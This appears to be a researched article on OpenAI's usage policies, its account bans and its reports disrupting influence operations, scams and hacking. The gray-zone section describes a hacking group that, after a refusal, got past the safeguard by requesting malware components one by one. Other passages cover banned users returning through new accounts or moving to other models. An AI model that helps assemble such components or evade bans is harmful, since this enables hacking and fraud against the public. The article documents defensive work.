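# OpenAI's usage policies and account bans as the basis of its threat disruption reports

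## What OpenAI's usage policies forbid and how they lead to a ban

Since February 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published reports on people who use its models for organised abuse. The cases include covert influence operations (deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them), online scams, hacking, and monitoring that appears to serve governments. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that October, OpenAI said it had "disrupted" over 40 networks, and by June 2026 the count had reached 61. Disruption takes different forms in different cases, but it always includes a ban, which ends the users' access to OpenAI's services.

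The Intelligence and Investigations team, or I2, does this work. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), the transcript of a public talk from June 2026, the investigator Ben Nimmo described I2 as "the next line of defense" behind the staff who train the models. Those staff teach a model to refuse requests that are too dangerous to answer for anyone, while I2 looks for abusers whose requests seem harmless one at a time. Nimmo said OpenAI decided to publish its reports because in early 2024 people were speculating freely about how criminals and governments might use AI, but had almost no information about how they actually did.

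OpenAI can ban an account without a court order or proof of a crime because the ban is based on a contract. In its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI stated that all the moderation it did on its own initiative during the reporting period was based on its terms and conditions. It relied on the law only when someone alleged a legal violation and the content broke none of the company's own rules.

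### The clauses behind the reports

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, is mostly a list of prohibited uses. Many are described in only a few words, and OpenAI defines few of them.

Scams clearly violate OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", a list that covers nearly everything a fraudster does with a chatbot. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a romance scam that found its victims through social media ads. An earlier network replied to Facebook posts about golf, hoping to attract American men in their forties who worked in medicine. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) also describes accounts that posed as law firms and US officials.

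Influence operations fall under a neighbouring clause that forbids "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" (demobilization means discouraging people from voting). OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. A campaign worker may use ChatGPT to summarise polling for colleagues or to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to generate messages for different segments of voters, even if a human reviews each one. The restriction applies equally to private users and official campaigns.

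But many influence operations are not aimed at elections. In June 2026, I2 reported on a network, nicknamed "data center bandwagon", whose fake American accounts blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. The deceit clause fits that case better than the election clause, as does a line in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) that forbids users from passing off the model's output as human work.

OpenAI forbids breaking into or damaging other people's systems, including through "malicious or abusive cyber activity". Phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over a password or opening a harmful file, also breaks the rule against deceit. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) lists phishing alongside fake storefronts and false reviews.

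The privacy clause forbids attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". The policies list narrower bans under it, on classifying people by their personal traits and on predicting crime from a profile alone. Insurance Journal mentions a small set of accounts, probably from China, whose users wanted information about US persons and the locations of federal buildings. Whether such a request breaks the privacy clause depends on how private the information is, which is not clear from the short news item.

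The last relevant clause, unlike the others, is conditional. It forbids use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners, case by case, and says it supports government uses that "strengthen democratic governance", subject to its principles on mass domestic surveillance and on human judgment over the use of force. Its reports often refer to "authoritarian" abuse, but the Usage Policies do not use that word. The approval requirement is what allows the company to serve one government and ban another.

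### Which text applied to which bans

OpenAI has rewritten its usage policies many times. The threat disruption reports from 2024 to June 2026 fall under three versions, and the current text is a fourth.

| In force from | Main change, by OpenAI's changelog | Reports from that period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | Clearer text, with guidance for each service | All reports of 2024 |
| 29 January 2025 | Clarified prohibitions under applicable laws | February, June and October 2025 |
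| 29 October 2025 | One set of rules for all products | February and June 2026 |
| 20 November 2026 | Approval rule now names law enforcement; clarified restrictions on training other models; approval required for services that give third parties direct access to the models | None of the above |

The match is approximate because OpenAI bans accounts before it publishes the report that describes the bans, so some bans in the February 2025 report were probably made under the older policy text. That text was also organized differently. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, described three separate lists, one universal and two for particular kinds of developer product.

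A capture of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) from 3 October 2025 already showed the new list, with an effective date of 29 October, and a capture from 7 November showed the same list in force. The October report came out between these captures, and OpenAI had posted a public discussion of it, *Event Replay* (2025), by 7 October. The bans in that report therefore fell under the January 2025 text, although a reader who checked the website that week would have found the newer one.

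This matters for only one set of cases, since the clauses on scams, elections, hacking and profiling read the same in both versions. OpenAI wrote in October that accounts with apparent links to Chinese government entities "violated our policies on national security uses", but the clause requiring approval for such uses had not yet taken effect. The same page of the report links to a separate statement of OpenAI's approach to AI and national security, which suggests that OpenAI meant that policy. In February 2026, the company banned accounts with links to Chinese law enforcement, although the approval clause then covered only "national security or intelligence purposes". OpenAI could have relied on the word "intelligence" or on the rule against deceit. Since November 2026 it no longer has to choose between them.

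The changelog also records an earlier, bigger shift. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that developers could not build tweet generators, and until November 2022 it required them to register their applications. It then dropped registration and announced that it would instead watch for violations by automated and manual means. Bans matter as much as they do today partly because OpenAI stopped checking most uses in advance.

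### Monitoring, loss of access and appeal

OpenAI monitors for violations with both software and human reviewers. According to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), it uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with known illegal or abusive ones), and it takes reports from users. OpenAI can respond to a violation with a ban, but it can also send a warning, stop a user from sharing something, or hide a custom chatbot from its store. It weighs legal requirements, the severity of the violation and the user's record when choosing a response.

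The power to ban is in the Terms of Use, the agreement for individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI may suspend or end access, or delete an account, if it determines any of the following:

- the user breached the Terms or the Usage Policies;
- the law requires the step;
- the use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, its users or anyone else.

OpenAI can invoke the risk ground even when a user has broken no rule. In the Usage Policies, it also reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes that this will protect its service or other people. The contract therefore allows a ban that doesn't clearly fit any clause, so the puzzle over dates affects how to read the reports but has little bearing on whether OpenAI could act. Business customers and developers sign separate terms.

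A banned user can appeal by email or through the support desk, and OpenAI reverses the ban if the appeal succeeds. On its page about the UK's Online Safety Act, OpenAI sets a target of ten business days for reviews, and longer for complex cases. It "may" tell users why it acted, but does not promise to. OpenAI reviews the appeals itself, and in its update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its platform safety teams write the usage policies, monitor use and take enforcement action. If a dispute continues after the appeal, the Terms require private arbitration in most cases and cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or what the user paid over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater.

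OpenAI can also remove people because of their location, regardless of what they typed. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea are absent from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, and anyone who uses the service from an unlisted place risks a block or suspension. OpenAI keeps a similar list for its API, the interface through which developers build on its models, and publishes no separate list of excluded countries. Using a payment method from an unsupported country also leads to a block, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. The Terms of Use add a narrower legal rule against use in, or for the benefit of, territories under US embargo.

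OpenAI could ban a propagandist in Moscow for location alone, because Russia is not on its list of supported countries. Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, where the scam networks in the October 2025 report were probably based, are on the list, so OpenAI has to cite the scams to ban those networks. In the report, OpenAI based its case on what users did, even when they were in unsupported countries, and mentioned location mainly in passing. It wrote that it could not confirm that one group of Korean-speaking hackers came from North Korea, and added that it blocks access from there anyway.

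### The China-linked accounts of October 2025

The October 2025 report includes a group of users who OpenAI believed had ties to Chinese government entities. OpenAI stressed that they appeared to be individual users, with no sign that whole institutions had adopted ChatGPT. Their requests varied widely.

One user, possibly connecting from China through a VPN (which hides a user's location), wanted promotional materials and project plans for a social media "probe". The tool would supposedly scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, on behalf of a government client. Another user asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". It would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people the authorities classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk.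 The proposal did not define that category. The user never asked ChatGPT to build the system, and OpenAI could not establish whether anyone had built it.

Other users made requests that were closer to research. One tried to find out who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The model returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers. Another user wanted a daily digest of breaking news relevant to China, including news about the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Dalai Lama's birthday.

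OpenAI banned all of these accounts. The Uyghur proposal describes a system for monitoring people without their consent and sorting them by ethnicity. The privacy clause in the current Usage Policies forbids this for private companies as well as police forces. The only open question is whether drafting a proposal counts as using the service "for" the monitoring.

By contrast, a foreign editor or a graduate student could request the same news digest every morning without violating any clause about content. The request is a violation only if the person works for a security or intelligence body that OpenAI has not approved. The Mongolian petition falls somewhere between these two cases, because someone looking for its organisers could be a journalist with a good reason or a security service with a bad one.

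For requests like the digest, the case for a ban depends entirely on who the user was. The report does not explain how OpenAI connected these people to the Chinese state. It uses words such as "apparently" and "likely", and for the news reader it offers no evidence beyond the requests themselves. The ban may well have been right, but the report does not give enough evidence to judge.

### The gray zone

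OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. It wrote in October 2025 that a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls into this category.

The hacking cases show why refusals cannot prevent all misuse. A Russian-speaking group asked for malware, and the model refused. The operators then asked for components, including code to turn a program into a form that runs directly in memory and code to read passwords stored in a browser. Each component has legitimate uses, and OpenAI thinks the group probably assembled them elsewhere. The Korean-speaking hackers used each account for a different small task, such as converting browser extensions from Chrome to Safari. At a scam centre in Myanmar, staff used ChatGPT to write schedules and assign desks and dormitory places.

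Political content raises the same difficulty. Nimmo's example in the June 2026 talk was a tweet in support of a candidate. An American who asks ChatGPT to write one and posts it under his own name has done nothing wrong. Someone with ties to Chinese law enforcement can make nearly the same request and post the result from a fake American account, and the model sees almost no difference. To block every political tweet would be "overkill", Nimmo said. (It would also come close to the rule of 2021.)

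Investigators look at behaviour across many requests, including the language of the prompts, the user's time zone, what else the person has told the model, and where the output ends up. In the data centre case, the operators wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese during Beijing business hours and had it edit reports that suggested their company worked for provincial governments. The posts then appeared in English under American-looking names. In a separate phishing case from October 2025, the email address behind one ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing messages, which is much stronger evidence than any prompt could be.

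Nimmo described some checks on this judgment. An investigator must consider innocent explanations, such as a citizen commenting on his own country's politics, then present the evidence to colleagues and get internal approval before acting. Some cases fail partway through, and the investigator drops them. This account comes from OpenAI's own staff. The procedure seems sensible as described, and judging behaviour rather than topics surely spares many ordinary users. But it also means that nobody can tell from the published rules alone whether a given request will lead to a ban.

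### Persuasion leaves the Preparedness Framework

The usage rules became more important in April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's procedure for testing new models for dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they need before release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how the models should behave), its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations into misuse.

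OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what older tools allow, and if its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI kept cybersecurity on the tracked list but concluded that persuasion does not meet the criteria, arguing that many of the problems it raises need solutions from society at large. It also left persuasion out of its Research Categories, which cover risks that do not yet qualify for tracking.

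Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be no longer treating persuasion as a core risk, and instead either leaving it to society and regulators or covering it under its existing guidelines on model development and use. The gray zone partly supports this change. If the harm in an influence operation comes from the false identity, as Nimmo argues, a laboratory test of how persuasively a model writes will miss it. But I2's methods detect hidden coordination, so they reveal little about a model that is very good at changing minds when its user hides nothing.

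OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, does list "harmful manipulation", including influence operations, among its systemic risks. The framework sets out three tiers of model capability for hacking but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand.

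## What OpenAI's case reports call a disruption

OpenAI has used "disrupting" in the titles of its threat reports since the first, in February 2024. In that report, it announced that it had disrupted five state-linked hacking groups with Microsoft's help, which in practice meant closing their accounts. OpenAI did not define the word in its reports of May 2024, October 2025 or February 2026, so readers must infer its meaning from how the company uses it.

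In OpenAI's case reports, "disruption" mainly means a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) uses "disrupted" and "terminated accounts" for the same action against the same five operations. STOIC, a commercial company in Israel, ran one of them, and OpenAI came closest to defining the term when it remarked that "technically we disrupted the activity, not the company". OpenAI could stop STOIC from using its models, but it had no power over the firm or its social media accounts. When Dark Reading published *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, OpenAI had not yet answered the magazine's question about exactly what it does to disrupt malicious actors.

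OpenAI sometimes does more than ban accounts. In May 2024 it also gave other companies "indicators", technical traces such as web domains that help them find the same actor. It said this was to increase the impact of its disruptions, which suggests that it saw sharing as an addition to disruption rather than part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) lists "disrupt" and "expose" as separate things the company does about influence operations. In October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI informed the relevant authorities about both operations it described. In the seven case studies of February 2026, by contrast, a ban is the only specific step OpenAI describes taking against the operators, apart from publishing the report.

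The word "disruption" can easily suggest more than banning accounts. In the February report, OpenAI also wrote that it had "taken down" many scam operations, meaning that it had banned their accounts. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (2026) reported that OpenAI "shut down two influence operations" that October. In that case, OpenAI had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts.

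### What the totals count

OpenAI's published totals cover different kinds of networks and different periods. In May 2024, it counted five influence operations over three months. Its totals of over 40 in October 2025 and 61 in June 2026 were for networks of all kinds, including scammers, hackers and people who mass-produced fake résumés to get remote jobs. In October 2026, it again counted only influence operations, reporting 30 over two and a half years.

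Even within one total, the cases vary greatly in size. The operation that OpenAI nicknamed "No Bell" was a single ChatGPT account. "Cyber Special Operations" was also a single account, linked to Chinese law enforcement, although its user described the work of at least hundreds of people. "Date Bait", a romance scam, was a cluster of accounts plus one API customer. The users behind "Trolling Stone", a campaign to defend an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, were probably spread over five countries. OpenAI does not say how many accounts each cluster contained. It is also unclear whether OpenAI counts an operation once or twice if it returns, as the Russian network "Stop News" did in 2025.

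The totals also depend on how many investigators OpenAI has and how fast they work. In May 2024 OpenAI wrote that its own AI tools had cut investigations from weeks or months to days. A rise from 40 networks to 61 could therefore reflect more abuse, faster detection or both, and neither total includes undetected cases.

### How investigators build a case

OpenAI's investigation of "No Bell" began with a lead from Meta. This is the only one of the seven February 2026 cases in which OpenAI names a source for its lead.

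Investigators then look for signs of who runs an account and which other accounts are connected to it. The users who had asked about US federal buildings also drafted emails in the name of a consulting firm in Hong Kong. They wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, the mainland standard, while Hong Kong normally uses traditional ones. They were active mostly during mainland business hours. In "Trolling Stone", the users wrote in two languages and from places far apart, but some generated comments on articles that others in the group had produced. One Russian speaker asked ChatGPT to translate instructions for a colleague in Pakistan, including how many posts to publish each day.

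Next, investigators search the internet for text that matches what the model wrote. The "No Bell" user wrote articles about African politics, and many appeared on African news sites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research archive or the university's library. Godsin's photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. On a Ghanaian site, someone had removed the em-dashes from one of the user's articles, probably to hide its origin, and left a garbled sentence where ChatGPT's version had been correct. In "Trolling Stone", a user edited an article on 26 October 2025 and it appeared online the next day.

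Matches like these show that someone used the text to deceive, but they depend on what is publicly visible. For example, OpenAI could not determine whether anyone had sent the Hong Kong firm's emails.

OpenAI publishes its case reports after it bans the accounts. Each case study in the February 2026 report has sections on the actor, the behaviour and the "completions" (what the users had the model produce), followed by an assessment of impact.

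### "Date Bait"

"Date Bait" targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI concluded that it very likely came from Cambodia, partly because some users said so. These users also gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis", and paid to show them on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A link in the ad opened a chat with an AI "receptionist", who flirted with the man and sent him on to Telegram. There, human staff and automated software continued the conversation and introduced him to fake dating platforms. A "mentor" then pressed him to pay for a series of tasks, such as buying a VIP card or covering a hotel deposit. In the final stage, which the scammers called the "kill", they invented one more large fee and blocked him after he paid. One letter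 demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a supposed data error. (OpenAI's caption converts this to $12,000, but at the exchange rate of early 2026 it was about $1,200.)

Investigators could also see from the accounts how the scam was managed. Staff used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports that listed each victim with an estimate of how much money the final "kill" could bring in.

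This is strong evidence of how the scam worked but weaker evidence of how much it earned. OpenAI begins the case study by describing a scam "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". In the section on impact, it explains that it relied mainly on what the scammers typed and could not verify their claims, which suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day. The estimate of hundreds of victims may be right, but a target who is still chatting has not necessarily lost any money, and scam workers have reasons to exaggerate when they report to a supervisor.

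OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and the API customer, which ended the scammers' access to its models for writing, translation and automated chat. The company does not say what happened to the scam afterwards. The advertisements, Telegram accounts and payment accounts were on other companies' services, and OpenAI does not say whether anyone removed them. It also does not say whether it warned any of the victims named in the daily reports, or whether the receptionist came back with another company's model. It wrote only that it is dedicated to working with industry peers and authorities. OpenAI had somewhat more to report about the fake law firms in the same publication, since the FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers had impersonated issued public warnings.

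### The Breakout Scale

For influence operations, OpenAI usually adds a rating on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before he joined the company and which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Cases from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | One of the two China-linked campaigns of June 2026 |
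| 2 | Several platforms without reaching real communities there, or several communities on one platform | The other campaign of June 2026 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food" |
| 4 | Mainstream media | "No Bell", "Trolling Stone" and the articles of "Bogus Bylines" |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people respond to it or repeat it | "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None by October 2026 |

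None of the five operations in the May 2024 report scored above 2.

The scale ranks operations by how their content spreads, so a higher category does not always mean a larger audience. "Trolling Stone" reached the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles, although its typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions. "Fish Food" may well have reached far more people than "Trolling Stone", since the network behind it has a Telegram channel with 1.4 million subscribers, but it stayed at the top of Category 3 because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat its content.

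Some operations are hard to rate. OpenAI put the public-facing part of one operation, "Vague Focus", at the low end of Category 2, but had too little evidence to assess its social engineering and other covert activity, which could have mattered more. In its coverage of the June 2026 campaigns, CyberScoop called third-party engagement "an imperfect but important indicator" of impact.

OpenAI rates how far an operation got, so the rating also doesn't measure whether the ban worked. OpenAI would have given the same rating if it had found the operation and left the accounts open. Measuring a ban's effect would require comparing the operation's reach before and after the ban.

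### Who controls the audience

"Fish Food" shows that an operation's reach may depend little on OpenAI. The accounts belonged to people linked to Rybar ("fisherman"), a pro-Russian network. These users prompted mostly in Russian and generated posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of the posts appeared on Rybar's own channels, and others on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to it.

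In one case, the main user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular tweet got over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the follower counts probably explained the gap better than the use of AI did. The sample is small and the wording varied, but the same model wrote all six tweets from the same prompt, so AI authorship cannot explain why one did so much better than another.

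OpenAI could not establish how the texts got from ChatGPT to these accounts. It could ban the person who generated them, but only X could remove the account with 600,000 followers. In "No Bell", Meta did ban the Facebook Pages that had carried the user's posts.

Nimmo similarly told Michigan Public (2024) that AI does not solve the problem of getting content in front of people in a credible way. He meant this partly as reassurance, since it explains why so many operations with AI-written posts fail. But it also implies that an operation with an existing audience loses much less from a ban, because it can write its own posts or use another model.

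### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that relied less on fake social media accounts and more on people and institutions that looked independent. The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", was the first OpenAI had placed in Category 5.

Its operators, who appeared to be based in Russia, targeted countries across Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They appear to have controlled the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Under the invented name Mia Clark, the operators hired and paid local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to *OpenAI Disrupts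 Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center, many of which contained original research.

The operation's biggest success came from an email that the operators claimed to have sent in May 2026, in which they posed as Lima's regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. The press coverage and the politician's response are public, but the claim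 that the fake email caused the event seems to rest mostly on the operators' account. The operators also took credit for things they had not done, and OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

The Category 5 rating applies to an operation that did most of its work without ChatGPT. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unidentified superior. They also used it to produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material.

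The ban therefore removed a faster way to write memos and some help with forgeries, but left the center, its staff and the operators' ability to send emails in someone else's name. It also meant that OpenAI could no longer read the operators' reports. According to CyberScoop, investigators had inferred who controlled the center from reports that discussed wages, hiring and firing. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught".

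Exposure probably did more damage to "Dark Clark" than the ban. A researcher at the center could now find out who was paying the salaries, and editors and school officials in the region had a reason to check who was writing to them. OpenAI had also informed the authorities, who could investigate people and money that the company has no access to. The report came too early to show whether any of them acted.

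The operators of "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian operation, invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the US and Iran, and to write emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles at roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. It rated the articles Category 4. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little attention and were rated Category 2. The activity looked like the work of a company for hire, but OpenAI could not identify the company.

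OpenAI did not name the outlets, according to Antoniuk, but NBC News found at least 21 of the articles on Middle East Monitor, a British site that has since taken down the authors' pages. Posts by one of the invented journalists were still up on the American site Daily Kos when NPR published its story. The latest article that OpenAI identified appeared in October 2026, the month of the report, so either the ban came only days before the report or outlets kept publishing the operation's work after the ban.

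The Iranians probably lost more from the ban than the Russians did. Linvill thought AI had given the Iranians English good enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled to produce a few years earlier. OpenAI nevertheless gave the Russian operation the higher rating, though it needed ChatGPT less.

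## What banned users did next

It is too early to tell what the groups behind "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" did after losing their accounts. For some older cases, the answer is partly known. Investigators sometimes catch a banned group on ChatGPT again or find its social media accounts still posting, and occasionally another AI company reports what looks like the same people. This evidence has a large gap because OpenAI can describe only the returns it catches and cannot tell a group that came back unnoticed from one that gave up.

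### Returning to ChatGPT

"Stop News" is the best-documented case of banned users returning. OpenAI first described the operation in *Operation “Stop News”* (2024), after following up technical traces that Meta had published. It appeared to be the work of a Russian marketing company, and its material ran on social media and on websites made to look like news outlets. A year later, *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that OpenAI had banned new accounts used to write for the same fake outlets in Africa and the UK. OpenAI does not say when the operators came back or how long they had access the second time.

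The operators had produced an unusual number of images in 2024, but now they rarely asked for any. They mostly asked for text, including scripts for short videos. An operator would typically paste in a long Russian text, ask ChatGPT for a video script, have it translate the script into French, and then ask for a description and hashtags. Some of the videos featured an AI-generated newsreader, apparently made with another company's tool. In the most elaborate cases, the operators cut a script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each piece to use in a separate video model.

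VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, also noticed that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their reports. Losing access to ChatGPT does not explain the drop, because the operators had regained access and could have made as many images as before. They may have decided that the images had given them away, in which case the publicity mattered more than the ban. Or they may have followed their audience to short video.

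The operation's audience was small. In August 2025 its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Two channels with the AI newsreader, one on YouTube and one on TikTok, had about 1,900 followers each. One TikTok video reached 63,300 views and another only 87, while the YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the YouTube videos or cited them in the media. These figures are not evidence that the first ban shrank the audience, because the follow-up has no earlier counts for comparison. OpenAI did lower the operation's Breakout Scale rating, but only to correct its original assessment.

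Two Iranian operations also reappeared. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reported a ban on five accounts used to write a small number of tweets and articles. These appeared on outlets belonging to the International Union of Virtual Media and to an operation that Microsoft calls STORM-2035, both of which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. The match does not show whether the same users had returned or colleagues had replaced them.

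Large scam centres "very often" try to restart after a disruption and change some of their behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025). OpenAI gives no figures for how many succeed or how soon. In one case it describes, WhatsApp banned a Cambodian network's fake investment groups, and the scammers wrote messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. One of these messages went to an OpenAI investigator they had been trying to defraud, so they could still reach at least some of their targets after losing the groups.

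In 2026, acting on a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned the accounts of another Cambodian network, probably based in or around the city of Poipet. The scammers posed as lovers, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, published on 31 July, that it had also taken steps "to make it harder for these actors to regain access". TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* summarised this as "blocking new registrations", a stronger claim than OpenAI made. OpenAI did not describe the steps or report whether they had worked.

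### The second account in Tumbler Ridge

A banned user can escape notice, as happened in a case of individual violence unrelated to the disruption reports. On 10 February 2026 a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Ann O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that the shooter had also used a second account.

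OpenAI already had a system for recognising people who open new accounts after a ban. The system missed the attacker's second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. The Canadian Press (2026) described the second account as her way around the ban, although the letter does not say when she opened it or what she used it for.

O'Leary promised that OpenAI would improve how it detects repeat violators and prioritize the most dangerous ones. It would also periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. The company had already loosened its criteria for alerting the police. Its staff had not referred the first account in June 2025 because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", but they would refer it under the new criteria. The letter came too early to show whether the promised changes worked.

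OpenAI could match this user to a name once the police had released it. The operators of a propaganda firm hide their location with a VPN and may share accounts with colleagues, so they are presumably harder to recognise when they return.

### Carrying on without ChatGPT

An operation can also continue without OpenAI's models. In 2025 OpenAI banned a small group of accounts that may have belonged to a Chinese influence operation. OpenAI named the operation "Nine—emdash Line", after the long dashes in its posts and the nine-dash line that marks China's claims in the South China Sea. The users had ChatGPT write attacks on the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, complaints about Vietnam's environmental record, and insults against Hong Kong's democracy activists.

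OpenAI acknowledged that part of this network kept operating on X after the ban. Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, had independently discovered these accounts and reported on them in August 2025. OpenAI does not say how long they continued or how the operators produced the later posts. By the time OpenAI published its report, X had suspended many of the accounts that posted ChatGPT's text. Most of the posts drew little or no response.

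Some of the material was still in use months later. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that an X account from a different China-linked campaign posted images of Marcos that "Nine—emdash Line" accounts had shared earlier. OpenAI did not consider this enough to show that the two campaigns were connected.

"Cyber Special Operations" describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user proposed six lines of attack, including negative comments, complaints from people posing as foreign residents, and anger about US tariffs. The model refused, and the user did not reply.

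At the end of October the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models. It followed five of the six proposals and left out the one about Inner Mongolia. The report named hashtags, and OpenAI found a few uses of one of them on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October.

The user said that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. In November, however, the same memes were appearing under a corrected hashtag in more natural Japanese. By late November, none of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108.

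The refusal did not close the account, because OpenAI decides on bans separately. The user could still get a document edited about two weeks later. OpenAI does not say when it banned the user. Investigators may have noticed the user in October and chosen to watch, or discovered the account only afterwards. A ban in mid-October would have kept the user from editing the status report with that account, but there is little reason to think it would have stopped the campaign.

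### Moving to other models

An operation that depended more on OpenAI's models lost much more. In 2024 a group that often praised Azerbaijan used OpenAI's API to run accounts for fake people on X and Facebook. The models wrote the accounts' biographies, analysed other users' posts, drafted replies in many languages and proofread them. In *Operation “A2Z”* (2024), OpenAI identified around 150 of these accounts and suspected there were more.

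OpenAI cut off the group's access in early June 2024. The accounts it had identified then posted nothing during the election periods in the EU, the UK and France, and some resumed only in late August. A few of the new posts looked AI-generated, but their text did not come from OpenAI's models.

The group's silence after the ban is the best evidence that a ban can stop an operation for a while. OpenAI argued that the group had used AI at so many steps that the ban disrupted many of them at once. This explanation is plausible, but the ban may not be the only cause, because OpenAI had also shared information with other companies. OpenAI does not say what those companies did with it.

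The people behind "A2Z" seem to have switched to the Claude models made by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) described a business that sold influence campaigns to clients in several countries. The business ran over 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, and used Claude to write their replies and decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though nothing they posted went viral. Anthropic banned the operator.

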